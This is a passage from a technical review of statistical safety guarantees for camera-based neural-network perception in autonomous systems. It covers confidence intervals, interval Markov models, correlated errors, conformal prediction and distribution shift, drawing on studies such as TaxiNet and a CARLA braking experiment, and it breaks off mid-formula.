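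The first two moves in the published model can be worked out by hand. An aircraft on the centreline and heading straight should carry on, but there is a 26.6% chance that the controller turns it right, mostly because the network mistakes its heading for a left one. Once the aircraft is right of the centreline and heading right, there is a 3.7% chance that the next estimates make the controller turn right again, which takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.98% chance of failure within two moves. Turning too far left is over a thousand times less likely, because the network recognises a left heading in 95.7% of images and a right heading in only 51.6%.

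Accuracy was also poor near the edge of the taxiway, where there is least room for error. For images from the leftmost range, the network output the correct position 25% of the time and the centre 38% of the time. An average over all images would hide this, since only 398 of the 11,108 came from that range.

Two simplifications in the model affect these figures. A single turn moves the aircraft a whole range sideways, so 0.98% is not a forecast for a real aircraft. The model also draws the position and heading errors independently, although a dark image could easily degrade both estimates.

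The TaxiNet study also tested a guard that rejects an image if certain patterns of activity inside the network suggest an error. The camera then takes another image, up to ten times. If none passes, the aircraft stops. About 82% of images passed, and the heading estimate was 76% accurate on those, up from 70%. The calculated probability of failure also fell. In the model, each new image has the same 82% chance of passing, however many have just been rejected, which is optimistic if the camera is facing a low sun.

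### What confidence intervals changed

The calculation so far uses observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. Four of these frequencies account for most of the 0.98% chance of failure within two moves. If each of the four true probabilities may lie anywhere in its 95% confidence interval, the chance of failure is between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

The TaxiNet study used a tool called FACT to compute a confidence interval for the safety of the whole system over complete runs, rather than a single figure with no stated reliability. FACT derives a formula for the probability of failure in terms of the unknown error rates, then searches for the formula's lowest and highest values when the rates stay within their confidence limits. The formula grows quickly with the length of the run, so FACT could not get beyond four time steps within two hours. PRISM, using the observed frequencies,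 took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

To extend the analysis to even four steps, the researchers left out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reporting a right heading when the aircraft was heading left. This made very little difference in a three-step test. That is plausible for TaxiNet, because seeing no such errors in 2,101 images puts an upper limit of 0.14% on their rate. With fewer images, leaving out unseen errors can exclude ones that matter.

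In the 2025 successor to this study, Watson and colleagues counted position and heading errors jointly and used separate tables for bright and dark images. In dark images of an aircraft that was centred and heading straight, the network output a left heading 621 times and the correct state 499 times. Watson and colleagues calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 time steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and heading straight.

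| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table describes an aircraft whose lighting changes at random from one image to the next. The risk it gives is far too low for an aircraft that taxis entirely in the dark and about ten times too high for one that taxis entirely in bright light. Watson and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for any order of bright and dark periods, provided the aircraft starts in a suitable condition. The bound is 1 − 0.694^k after k periods, which reaches 84% after five. All these results assume the observed frequencies are exact, so they have a β but no α.

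### From counts to an interval model

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) includes the uncertainty in the frequencies without FACT's large formula. Engineers build and check it in five steps:

1. Divide the possible states of the machine into cells, for example by distance and speed, and divide the network's possible estimates in the same way.
2. Run the network on labelled images from each cell and count how often each estimate occurs.
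3. Turn every count into a confidence interval, with α divided by the total number of intervals.
4. For every combination of cell and estimate, calculate the controller's command and list all the cells the machine could reach from any point in its current cell.
5. Give the model to a model checker, which looks for the probabilities within the intervals, and the next cells on the lists, that make a safe run least likely.

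Suppose a team divides a braking car's distances and speeds into 100 cells and chooses α = 0.05. In one cell, the network misses the obstacle in 10 of 200 images. The 95% interval for that cell's miss rate alone is 2.4% to 9.0%. To cover all 100 cells together, the team splits α evenly among them, so each interval may have only a 0.05% chance of being wrong. This widens the cell's interval to 1.3% to 12.7%.

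The model checker works backwards from the end of the run, so when it gets to this cell it already has a safety bound for each cell the car could reach next. Suppose that a car that brakes ends up in one of two cells, with bounds of 99.9% and 99.5%, and a car that doesn't brake ends up in one of two others, with bounds of 90% and 80%. The worst case combines the lower bound in each pair with the highest permitted miss rate:

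0.873 × 99.5% + 0.127 × 80% = 97.0%.

The result would be 98.5% with the observed miss rate of 5%, and 97.7% with the ordinary 95% interval. The 97.0% becomes the bound for this cell, and the calculation continues with the cells the car could have come from.

If the network has more than two possible estimates, the model checker first gives each one its lowest permitted probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous estimates until they reach their upper limits. It may choose different values each time the car passes through a cell, although the real network's error rates stay the same. This makes the bound lower than necessary but keeps the calculation fast, because each step involves only one cell.

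### When the error rate changes within a cell

An interval for the average detection rate in a cell may not cover the rate at every distance, which is why Cleaveland and colleagues widen it. To estimate how much the rate changes, they fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the detection rate as a function of distance. They then find the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest values within the cell, and widen the interval

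from [low, high] to [low − δ, high + δ].

In the synthetic test by Cleaveland and colleagues, the detection-rate curve falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres, so the interval for a cell covering that range widens by 24 percentage points at each end. The interval for a one-metre cell near the middle of the curve widens by only 2.5 points at each end, but narrower cells contain fewer images and need a smaller share of α. Using the full δ at both ends is also conservative. If the average lies halfway between the highest and lowest rates, half of δ would be enough. In the synthetic test, the safety estimates still contained the observed value with 70% of δ.

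The theorem by Cleaveland and colleagues assumes that δ is at least as large as the true change in the detection rate within each cell. This holds if the logistic curve describes the detector well, but they do not prove that it does. They report that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave a theoretical analysis of it to future work. A detector might fail only between 31 and 32 metres, perhaps because the obstacle then lines up with a road sign, and a smooth curve would miss this failure. More images alone can't rule it out, because the detector could always fail over a range narrower than the spacing between the distances sampled. The earlier error-bound proofs by Dean and colleagues needed a smoothness assumption for the same reason.

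Cleaveland and colleagues tested the whole method in the driving simulator CARLA, using a version of the object detector YOLO11 and a parked red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They built the perception model from 181,000 images collected over 500 drives towards the Prius at 6 metres per second. In a separate test with the braking system on, the simulated car approached the Prius 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

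The system crashes two times out of three, and Cleaveland and colleagues tested whether the calculation would predict that it is unsafe. For each method, they used PRISM to compute the lowest and highest probability of a safe run that the model allows, and they repeated this for a range of cell widths.

| Method | Did the computed range contain the true safety probability? |
|---|---|
| Observed frequencies without intervals | Never |
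| Confidence intervals without widening | Only with narrow cells |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve alone | Not with narrow cells |
| Confidence intervals with widening | At every cell width |

The failure of the observed frequencies is the clearest result, because engineers would normally use them to fill in the table. The success of the full method is weaker evidence, because a range from 0% to 100% would also always contain the true value, and Cleaveland and colleagues describe their own ranges as quite conservative for wide cells in the synthetic test. The third row also raises a doubt about the widening, because δ comes from the same logistic curve that did not describe YOLO11 well enough to give valid results by itself.

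The intervals also treat the 181,000 images as independent, although they come from only 500 drives. The model assumes that detection depends only on distance, so it uses images from a steady approach at 6 metres per second to represent a car braking hard from 20 metres per second.

### A verified bound of 69% for a system that never failed

Peper and colleagues apply the interval model to networks with many possible estimates. In their simulated waypoint task, an agent starts at the corner of a 12-by-12-unit square and has 100 time steps to get within two units of a target without touching the far walls. It knows its own position, but its estimate of the target's position contains random noise. Peper and colleagues divide the square into 576 cells, collect 200 estimates in each, and build a model with about 16,000 transitions.

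With α = 0.05, PRISM computed a minimum probability of success of 69.1% when starting from the corner. Across the ten starting points listed, this minimum ranged from 69.1% to 84.3%, with higher values closer to the target.

The agent succeeded in all 4,000 test runs in an unchanged environment, which by the zero-failure rule shows with 95% confidence that it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If a team can safely and cheaply carry out thousands of complete runs, testing the agent directly gives a far stronger bound than the interval model. The interval model, however, gives a bound for every starting cell, and a team that changes the controller can reuse the error counts and repeat only the calculation.

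Most of the difference between 69% and 99.9% probably comes from the cells. The model covered every transition in the real runs, but those made up only about a fifth of the transitions it allowed. The worst case is free to use the other four fifths. Peper and colleagues also varied the size of the cells while keeping α at 0.05:

| Width of a cell | Lower bound on the probability of success |
|---|---|
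| 1.0 | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 69.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.98% |

The agent moves at most 0.7 units per step, so it can begin and end a step in the same one-unit cell. Because the model doesn't record where in the cell the agent is, in the model's worst case the agent can stay there until time runs out. This may explain the very low bounds for large cells.

The 99.98% in the last row is harder to explain. The main experiment also used cells 0.5 units wide and an α of 0.05, but its highest bound was 84.3%. Elsewhere, Peper and colleagues give 58.37% for the unchanged environment. They mention that the noise varied between experiments, which could explain the differences, but they don't state the noise level or the starting point for the 99.98%. It would therefore be unwise to cite that figure as evidence of how tight the method can be.

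For the mountain car, with 1,008 cells, the model has about 23,000 transitions. Peper and colleagues report a lower bound of 99.91% from two starting states, at positions 0.2 and 0.3, with the car already moving towards the goal at or close to its top speed. The goal is at 0.45, and under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, a car in either state reaches it within four steps even at full reverse throttle. The network's errors cannot keep the car from the goal, so the result does not test perception. The hard part is building up speed from the bottom of the valley, and Peper and colleagues give no bound for a car that starts there.

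The published algorithm lists the possible next cells by calculating the controller's commands only at the corners of each combination of cell and estimate. This is a weakness for the mountain car in particular, because a neural controller might output the same throttle at every corner and a different one somewhere in between. The model would then lack a transition that the real car can make. The model covered every transition in the recorded runs, which is some evidence that none are missing but doesn't prove it.

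### Correcting across cells

As printed, Peper and colleagues' algorithm for computing the intervals divides α among the estimates in a cell but not among the cells, so with α = 0.05 the 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately. If each of the 576 cells in the waypoint task had exactly a 95% chance of having all its intervals correct, and the cells were independent, the whole table would be correct with probability 0.95^576, or about 10⁻¹³.

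The true probability is higher because Clopper–Pearson intervals usually contain the true value more often than their stated confidence level. The safety bound can also hold when an interval is wrong. The error may affect a cell the machine rarely visits, or the worst case may be so pessimistic elsewhere that the bound still holds, as it evidently did in the waypoint task. But the nested theorem requires the whole model to be correct with 95% probability, and the printed algorithm does not support that.

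Choosing a smaller α within the range that Peper and colleagues tried does not solve the problem. Their smallest value for the mountain car was 0.001, and summing it over 1,008 cells gives a union bound of 1.008, which provides no guarantee. With this bound, an overall α of 0.05 requires about 0.00005 per cell, one-twentieth of their smallest value.

This correction makes the intervals considerably wider. In the mountain-car model, each cell has 100 images and 11 ranges of position error. If one range occurs in 50 of the 100 images, its interval grows from 36–64% to 28–72%. For a range that never occurs, the upper limit rises from 5.9% to 12.2%. Bringing it back to 5.9% would take 214 images per cell, or about 216,000 in total instead of 101,000. Since the extra data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells, roughly twice as much data covers a thousand times as many intervals.

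### Errors that never occurred in the data

The algorithm printed in Peper and colleagues' paper loops only over the estimates that occurred in each cell. If the network did not make a particular error in a cell, that error gets no interval and the model leaves it out, even though the data are compatible with a rate of almost 6%. Such omissions are likely to be common. An error with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 images, so if each of the 1,008 cells had one such error, the model would omit it in about 370 of them.

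The obvious fix is to give these errors an interval from zero to the upper limit. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that some model-checking algorithms require each interval either to start above zero or to be exactly zero. For those algorithms, a team can use a tiny positive number as the lower end, which hardly changes the result for a run of limited length. An interval of exactly zero would also meet the requirement, but it would leave the error out again.

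Separate intervals have a more serious drawback. Suppose the network's position error falls in the middle range in 80 of 100 images and in each neighbouring range in 10. After the correction for all 1,008 cells, the lower limits of these three probabilities are 57.8%, 1.5% and 1.5%. The model checker may distribute the remaining 39% among the eight ranges that never occurred, with up to 12.2% in each. In the worst case, the error would then fall in those eight ranges 39% of the time. If it did so that often, at least one such error would almost certainly have appeared in the 100 images.

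Limiting the combined probability of the ranges that never occurred avoids this. A team could use half of α for the separate intervals and the other half for all 2,048 possible sets of ranges in each cell. The zero-failure rule and the union bound then limit that combined probability to about 17%. The interval model can express this limit with an extra step that first decides whether the estimate is one that occurred in the data. If it isn't, the model checker chooses the most dangerous estimate that never occurred.

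## What must be true of the data for the guarantee to hold?

An interval model can include every possible error, even those that never occurred in the data, and still greatly overstate how safe a car is. The calculation of α treats the images as independent draws, and the calculation of β treats each error as a new draw that depends only on the current state. Both assumptions can be wrong even if the roads, weather and traffic stay as they were when the team collected its data.

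### Images from one drive resemble each other

The 500 drives in the braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues produced an average of 362 images each, taken roughly a tenth of a second apart. Images this close together tend to share errors, so the 181,000 images provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would give an equally precise estimate. Suppose there are n images in total, with m from each drive, and the errors in any two images from the same drive have correlation ρ. The variance of the observed error rate is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent images, so

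effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

As the correlation ρ between images from the same drive rises from 0 to 1, the effective sample size falls from n, the number of images, to the number of drives. With 362 images per drive, 181,000 images are equivalent to about 39,000 independent images at a correlation of 0.01, and to about 4,900 at 0.1.

Cleaveland and colleagues calculate a separate interval for each range of distances. This reduces the problem of correlation between images from the same drive, because each drive contributes only a few images to each range. A five-metre range contains about 4,300 images, or eight or nine per drive. Suppose the detector is right half the time in this range, but is either always right or always wrong within a single drive. The effective sample size is then 500, the number of drives. A 95% interval calculated from 4,300 independent images would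 extend 1.5 percentage points either side of the observed rate, but one calculated from 500 would extend 4.5 points. The shorter interval would miss the true rate about half the time, instead of the intended 5%. A one-metre range has fewer than two images per drive, so even in the worst case the effective sample size is more than half the number of images.

A team rarely knows ρ, and can't estimate it if the network made no errors. It can avoid needing ρ if it samples by run, for example by picking one random image per range from each drive and discarding the rest. The Clopper–Pearson interval is then valid if the drives are independent.

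The team could also count a whole drive as a failure if any of its images contains an error. Suppose a network makes no errors on 30,000 images from 100 drives toward an obstacle. If the images were independent, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be 0.01%. Counting drives instead gives a limit of 3.0% on the share of drives with at least one error, and the average error rate per image can't be higher than that share. This limit is 300 times as high, and filming at a higher frame rate would not reduce it.

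Separate drives can also be related. If a team makes 500 drives over ten days, it has only ten independent samples of anything that stays the same all day, such as haze or a smear on the lens. To make a claim about all days, the team should therefore sample by day.

### Ten images may be no better than one

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of images, and the car can stop in time if the detector finds the obstacle in at least one of ten images. The probability of a crash depends on how the misses are related, as the following table shows. The overall miss rate is 10% in every row.

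| Relationship between misses | Probability of missing all ten |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50% chance that a miss follows a miss | 0.02% |
| 90% chance that a miss follows a miss | 3.9% |
| Lighting decides the outcome for the whole drive | 10% |

A table of error probabilities for each state can't show whether misses are independent or share a cause such as lighting. Suppose a team records 1,000 drives, each with one image from each of ten distance cells, and about 10% of the images in each cell are misses. If the misses are independent, the set of about 100 drives with a miss varies from cell to cell. If lighting causes the misses, the same 100 or so drives have a miss in every cell. The table looks the same in both cases because it contains only the miss rate for each cell.

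Confidence intervals don't solve this problem. With α = 0.05 divided among the ten cells, each interval has an upper end of about 13%. The model checker multiplies these rates and gets a crash probability of 0.13^10, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, when the true probability may be 10%. Even if all ten intervals contain the true miss rate, the real machine is outside the family that the model checker examined, because that family includes only machines whose misses are independent of earlier misses. The α for the intervals does not include this risk.

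In the equations of Peper and colleagues, the environment contributes a new random value at every time step. This suits their experiments, in which random noise disturbs the position estimates or the images, but not conditions that persist from one image to the next, such as an obstacle's colour or a low sun. Cleaveland and colleagues similarly assume in their proof that the chance of detection depends only on the current state. Peper and colleagues also collected their data by placing the machine in each cell in turn, so the data contain no sequences of images that could show whether errors are related.

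One remedy is to add the cause to the state. If the model has separate tables for good and bad lighting, with miss rates of 0% and 100%, and keeps the lighting fixed during a run, it gives the correct crash probability of 10%. The separate TaxiNet tables for bright and dark images work this way. However, a team can do this only for causes it has thought of and can label.

The team can also use recorded runs to test for independence, by comparing how often a miss follows a miss with how often a miss follows a detection in the same state. A large difference shows that the errors are not independent. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they are. Suppose a fault blinds the detector for an entire drive once in 10,000 drives. There is a 90% chance that it won't appear in 1,000 recorded drives, but it makes the crash probability at least one in 10,000, which is a million times the figure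 for independent misses.

Without an assumption about how misses on different images are related, the miss rate implies only that the probability of missing all ten images is at most 10%, the probability of missing any given one. To get a better bound, the team needs data on whole runs, for example to calibrate on the worst error in each run.

### The controller changes what the camera sees

Suppose a network's error exceeds a two-metre margin in 1% of images taken from straight ahead and 20% of images taken at an angle. A team records runs in which 5% of the images are taken at an angle, so the error exceeds the margin in 1.95% of all images. The team then gives the margin to the controller, which begins to steer around obstacles earlier to keep its distance. Half of the images are now taken at an angle, so the overall rate rises to 10.5%, although neither the network nor the environment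 has changed.

The team could allow for this by giving more weight to the calibration images that resemble what the new controller will see. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes weighted conformal prediction for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and label does not. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) extends this to nested guarantees, using unlabelled examples of the new mix, which a team could collect by running the new controller. In the example, each image taken at an angle would count as ten images and every other image as about half of one, which would reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 190. The weights also depend on the mix of images, which the weighted margin may change by altering how the controller steers.

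A table with a separate error rate for each state does not depend on how often the machine visits each state, so Peper and colleagues could build theirs without running the controller. But the table must include everything about the state that affects the errors. Cleaveland and colleagues built the table for the braking car from slow, steady drives and included only distance, so it leaves out any blur or camera tilt caused by high speed or hard braking. They could check whether this matters by comparing the table's detection rates at each distance with those from their 500 test drives with the braking system on.

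### Calibrating on whole environments

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit and colleagues call this problem closed-loop distribution shift and avoid it by calibrating on the worst error from any state. Their four-legged robot has to walk about seven metres across a room without hitting any chairs. A pre-trained network uses a depth camera to draw boxes around the chairs, and the robot may walk into a chair if part of it is outside the boxes. The calibration has three steps:

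1. In each of 400 simulated rooms, run the network from 2,000 sampled robot states.
2. For each room, find the smallest distance by which every box must grow on each side so that the boxes contain all visible chairs from all 2,000 states.
3. Apply conformal prediction to these 400 distances, with the rank chosen so that a nested guarantee holds.

Dixit and colleagues set ε = 0.15 per room and α = 0.01. At this sample size, the margin is allowed to be too small for about 43 of the 400 calibration rooms, fewer than the 60 expected at a 15% rate. With probability at least 99% over the random draw of calibration rooms, the enlarged boxes contain every visible chair at all the sampled states in at least 85% of new rooms. This guarantee doesn't depend on the robot's route, so it can be used with any controller that keeps the robot out of the boxes and out of areas it has not yet seen.

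Because the guarantee holds for any route, the 800,000 views count as only 400 samples, and the boxes grow by about 0.75 metres on each side. A margin based on the average over states would be 0.05 metres. To keep the large boxes from blocking every route, the robot treats an area as occupied only if it was inside a box in every view so far. This is safe because, if each set of enlarged boxes contains the chairs, the area they have in common does too.

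Dixit and colleagues compared the two margins in 100 new simulated rooms. They also changed the planner, the part of the controller that chooses the route, to put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal. A chair counts as missed if the robot treated part of it as free space at any point in the run.

| Margin based on | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a collision | Runs with a missed chair |
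|---|---|---|---|
| Average over states | 1 | 14% | 54% |
| Average over states | 10 | 2% | 64% |
| Worst state in each room | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst state in each room | 10 | 0% | 2% |

The worst-state margin stayed well within the permitted 15%. The average margin's failure is harder to interpret because that margin limits misses to 15% of views, whereas the last column counts runs with at least one miss. If the robot took ten independent views, each with a 15% chance of missing a chair, about 80% of runs would have a miss even with no shift in states. The figures therefore combine the effect of the controller with the accumulation of errors over a run. With the average margin, collisions fell from 14% to 2% as the measured shift increased, although Dixit and colleagues write that more shift led to more collisions. Misses rose from 54% to 64%, but with 100 rooms this could be chance.

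They also tested a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. With the worst-state margin it was safe in 27 of 30 trials (90%), while with the average margin it hit a chair in half of them. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the 90% safety rate is 73% to 98%, so the tests are consistent with the guaranteed 85% but do not confirm it. The theorem doesn't cover these trials, because calibration used simulated rooms with one to five chairs, while the real rooms had four to eight.

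The guarantee also requires the obstacles to stand still and the robot to know its own position. The calibration used 2,000 sampled states, so a claim about every position also requires assuming that the network doesn't do much worse between them. Errors at neighbouring positions may be correlated, because random sensor errors can be part of the environment. Dixit and colleagues note that it is harder to include errors that change over time at the same position.

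### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every state

Even with the right mix of states, a margin that covers 90% of errors on average may fail every time at one particular distance, and the car may pass through that distance on every run. A team would like a margin that covers the error with at least 90% probability at each state separately. Vovk proved that no method can usefully guarantee this if the states vary continuously and the team assumes nothing about the distribution of the data. At practically every state, a method with this guarantee would have to give an infinite margin for at least 90% of calibration sets.

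The reasoning can be illustrated with a car that is 31.4 metres from an obstacle and a team that has 1,000 calibration images:

1. Choose a range around 31.4 metres that is so narrow that only one image in a million falls within it. With 99.9% probability, none of the 1,000 images does.
2. Imagine a second network that gives the same estimates outside this range but is wrong by a kilometre inside it. With 99.9% probability, the calibration data are the same for both networks.
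3. The guarantee must also hold for the second network, so for at least 90% of its calibration sets, the margin at 31.4 metres must be at least a kilometre.
4. Since the data are almost always the same, the margin must also be at least a kilometre for at least 89.9% of the first network's calibration sets, even if that network never makes an error.

The range can be arbitrarily narrow and the error arbitrarily large, so no finite margin is enough. For a network that outputs labels, Vovk showed that each possible label must be in the prediction set at least 90% of the time. If the labels are "obstacle" and "clear road", the set contains both at least 80% of the time, and a cautious car would brake almost everywhere.

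The result does not apply to a state with a positive probability of occurring, because a large enough sample will include that state repeatedly. It also does not apply if the team assumes a specific form for the data. Vovk mentions, for example, that useful guarantees at every input are possible for a linear model with normally distributed errors. Nobody has a comparable model for a camera and a neural network, so in practice teams settle for a weaker guarantee than coverage at every state.

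The simplest compromise is to calibrate each group separately. Vovk gives the example of a 5% overall error rate that is 10% for men and 0% for women, and shows that separate calibration guarantees the chosen rate for both. A carmaker could do the same for day and night. Each group needs its own images. The guarantee is still an average within each group, so the night margin could fail for every cyclist in dark clothing.

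Groups can also overlap, since one image can show a cyclist at night in the rain. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets one margin rule for many overlapping groups and bounds how far each group's coverage can be from the target. The bound gets looser as the number of groups increases and as the group becomes rarer. With 10,000 images, a 90% target and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone is 5 percentage points for a group that makes up half of the images, and 53 points for a group that makes up 5%. This makes the bound useless for the rare group, although its 500 images alone would give a fairly precise estimate of its coverage.

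A team might instead want to protect every group above a certain size without listing them. A margin that misses 0.1% of all images has a miss rate of at most 10% in any group that makes up at least 1% of images, even if all the misses fall in that group. This solution is crude because it widens the margin everywhere. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, investigate targets between average coverage and coverage at every input. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), they show that the problem remains difficult even with these relaxed targets.

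*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) lets the team choose a family of changes in the mix of inputs and guarantees coverage under all of them. If the team can describe how a new controller might change the time spent at each distance, it could include those changes in the family, and the margin would remain valid under any of them. To do this, the method varies the margin's width with the input, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction uses the same width everywhere.

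Smoothness allows conclusions about single states, as in the widened intervals of Cleaveland and colleagues. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* also describes a local guarantee that gives most weight to inputs near a chosen point. This guarantee approaches coverage at that point as the neighbourhood shrinks, but a smaller neighbourhood contains fewer images, and the margins must be recalculated for every new point.

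### Wrong labels

All these methods count errors by comparing the network's output with a label, which they treat as correct. If the network and the annotator both overlook a pedestrian in a dark image, the team counts no error. The true error rate can therefore exceed the observed one by as much as the rate of wrong labels. If 0.5% of labels might be wrong, the team can't claim an error rate of 0.1%, however many images it has.

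Checking only the images where the network and the label disagree makes this worse, because it can only remove errors from the count. The team should also relabel a random sample of images where the two agree, preferably using a different sensor. For measured distances, if the reference measurement may be off by 0.2 metres, the team adds 0.2 metres to the margin.

### Which assumptions can data test?

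The table below lists the assumptions for an unchanged environment. "In part" means that data can show that an assumption is false but not that it is true.

| Assumption | Methods that need it | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Samples are independent | Clopper–Pearson intervals, nested conformal margins and PAC-Bayes bounds | In part, by comparing errors within and between drives |
| Errors are independent over time, given the state | Markov chains and interval models | In part, by comparing what follows a miss and what follows a detection, but rare lasting faults may not appear |
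| The data match the states the final system visits | Margins calibrated on images or runs; tables need it only within each cell | Yes, with new runs under the final controller |
| Errors change smoothly between states | The error bounds of Dean and colleagues, the widened intervals of Cleaveland and colleagues, and *Perceive With Confidence* between its sampled states | In part, by sampling more densely |
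| Labels are correct | All methods that use labelled data | Yes, by relabelling a random sample with a more accurate method |

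## What remains of the guarantee when the deployment environment differs?

Suppose a carmaker collects its data in a dry summer and then sells the car to people who drive it in winter. Both numbers in the nested guarantee, α and β, refer to the environment E that supplied the data. Here, α limits the chance that the summer data give a wrong model of the network's summer errors, and β limits the risk of a summer run. The guarantee still holds for summer driving, but it gives no information about winter.

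The conditional safety bound carries over to winter. If the network's winter probabilities lie inside the summer intervals and the dynamics have not changed, a winter run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. The team has no evidence that the winter probabilities lie inside those intervals, and α does not provide any.

### Measuring whether the old model still fits

Peper and colleagues collect labelled runs from the new environment E′ and calculate how strongly these support the old model. They do this separately for each cell of the state space:

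1. Start with a prior belief about the probabilities of the network's possible estimates. They use a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which treats every combination of probabilities that add up to 1 as equally plausible.
2. Count how often each estimate occurs in the new data, and add the counts to the parameters of the prior, which all start at 1. The result is the posterior, the updated belief.
3. Draw many sets of probabilities from the posterior.
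4. Calculate the share of these sets in which every probability lies inside its old interval. This share is 1 − γ for the cell.

In the mountain-car illustration, 28 new images of one cell fall into four of the 11 ranges of position error, with counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7. The posterior parameters are 4, 8, 12 and 8 for those ranges and 1 for each of the other seven. The prior still has a large influence, since the seven ranges that never occurred have an expected total probability of 7/39, or 18%.

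In the braking-car example with 100 cells, the corrected interval for one cell's miss rate ran from 1.3% to 12.7%. The table shows what 100 new images of that cell would imply, with only two possible estimates to keep the calculation simple.

| Misses in 100 new images | Posterior share inside the old interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 12 | 52% |
| 20 | 1.5% |

The first row shows that a poor fit does not always mean danger. If a network misses nothing in the new environment, its miss rate is probably below the old interval, which is still a misfit under this method. For a simple detector, a team could check only the upper end of the interval, but when a network has many possible estimates, it is harder to determine which changes are harmless.

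Peper and colleagues tested the method on their waypoint task, with 1,000 runs in each environment. They created shifts by adding a constant offset to the noise in the agent's estimates. They used the median share to summarise all the cells.

| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Median 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|
| Four unshifted datasets | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Ten shifted datasets, offsets 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.0000 |

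The two groups were perfectly separated, but the shifts were severe. Even the smallest offset, 2.45 units, exceeds the goal's radius of 2 units, and about half of the runs failed. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if the 99% confidence interval for its success rate lay entirely below the model's lower bound of 58.37%. They left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about moderate shifts, which a team would be most likely to overlook.

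They suggest that a threshold such as 0.5 would separate the two groups. But in their test of different cell sizes, which apparently involved no shift, the median was between 0.31 and 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the model every time.

### From the median cell to the whole model

Theorem 2 of Peper and colleagues extends the safety bound to the new environment. Its proof repeats the proof for the old environment with γ in place of α, so it requires the complete set of error probabilities to lie inside the model. A median share of 0.78 does not establish this, because half of the cells could still have a share of zero.

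Each cell has its own prior and counts, so the beliefs about different cells are independent, and the belief that all cells fit is the product of their shares. If each of the 576 cells in the waypoint task had a share of 0.78, the product would be about 10⁻⁶². A 95% belief in the whole model would require an average share of about 0.9999.

Peper and colleagues also consider using the lowest share of any cell, which they describe as conservative. They prefer the median because a cell with few new images gets a low share even when nothing has changed. But even the lowest share is too high for the theorem, since two cells with shares of 0.9 have a joint share of 0.81. A valid γ for the whole model is one minus the product of the cells' shares, or more simply the sum of their γ values.

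The published algorithm covers only cells that occur in the validation data, and runs that all start in the same corner may never visit some of the others. If a cell has no new data, the team has to collect images there or prove that the machine cannot reach it. If the network makes an error in the new environment that never occurred in the old data, the old model may have no interval for it. The algorithm has no rule for this case, but a sound check would have to count the cell as a misfit.

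### A belief about a frequency

As printed, Theorem 2 states its outer probability over the validation dataset, as if γ were a frequency across repeated datasets. The definition of γ instead uses the posterior, which is a belief given the one dataset the team has. The printed inner probability also refers to runs in the old environment, although the proof concerns the new one. With both corrected, the theorem is

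Pr over M, given D^val and the prior [ Pr over τ from M ( τ is safe ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ,

where M is a possible version of the machine in the new environment. The proof still works, because every M inside the old model is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

The claim coherently combines a belief with a frequency, just as someone can be 95% sure that a coin lands heads at least 99% of the time. But the 95% no longer means that at least 95 of 100 teams using the procedure would make a true claim. It would mean this if the environments were random draws from the prior, which is implausible here. Under a uniform prior over 11 ranges, the network's estimate falls in the correct range only 9% of the time on average, no better than guessing.

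α does not appear in the theorem at all. Once the intervals are fixed, they are just numbers, and it no longer matters whether they were correct for the old environment. A team should therefore not add α to γ. The choice of α still has an indirect effect, because wider intervals raise 1 − γ.

Peper and colleagues chose the Bayesian approach because they wanted a measure that falls gradually as the fit gets worse, whereas an ordinary hypothesis test would only reject or fail to reject the old model. Such a measure is useful when data are scarce. If the network misses 1 of 20 new images in the braking-car cell, the posterior share inside the old interval is 74%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, from 0.1% to 25%, extends beyond the old interval on both sides, so it does not establish that the old interval still holds. But the 74% depends on the prior, and a prior worth ten images with a mean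 miss rate of 10% gives 84%. With 5 misses in 100 images, both priors give about 99%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval of 1.6% to 11.3% also lies inside the old one.

With that much data, a team can make a frequentist claim about the new environment. It can also discard the old intervals, build a new perception model from the new images, and run the model checker again. Peper and colleagues built the waypoint model in about two minutes on a laptop. Labelling the images takes the most effort, and their validation step requires labelled images too.

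### Correcting for a known change in the mix of inputs

A team without labels from the new environment can try to extend the guarantee in advance. Weighted conformal prediction does this when only the mix of inputs changes, for example when a car drives at night more often. Each calibration image gets a weight w(x), the ratio of its probability in the new environment to its probability in the old one. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, the margin for a new image x is the smallest m that satisfies

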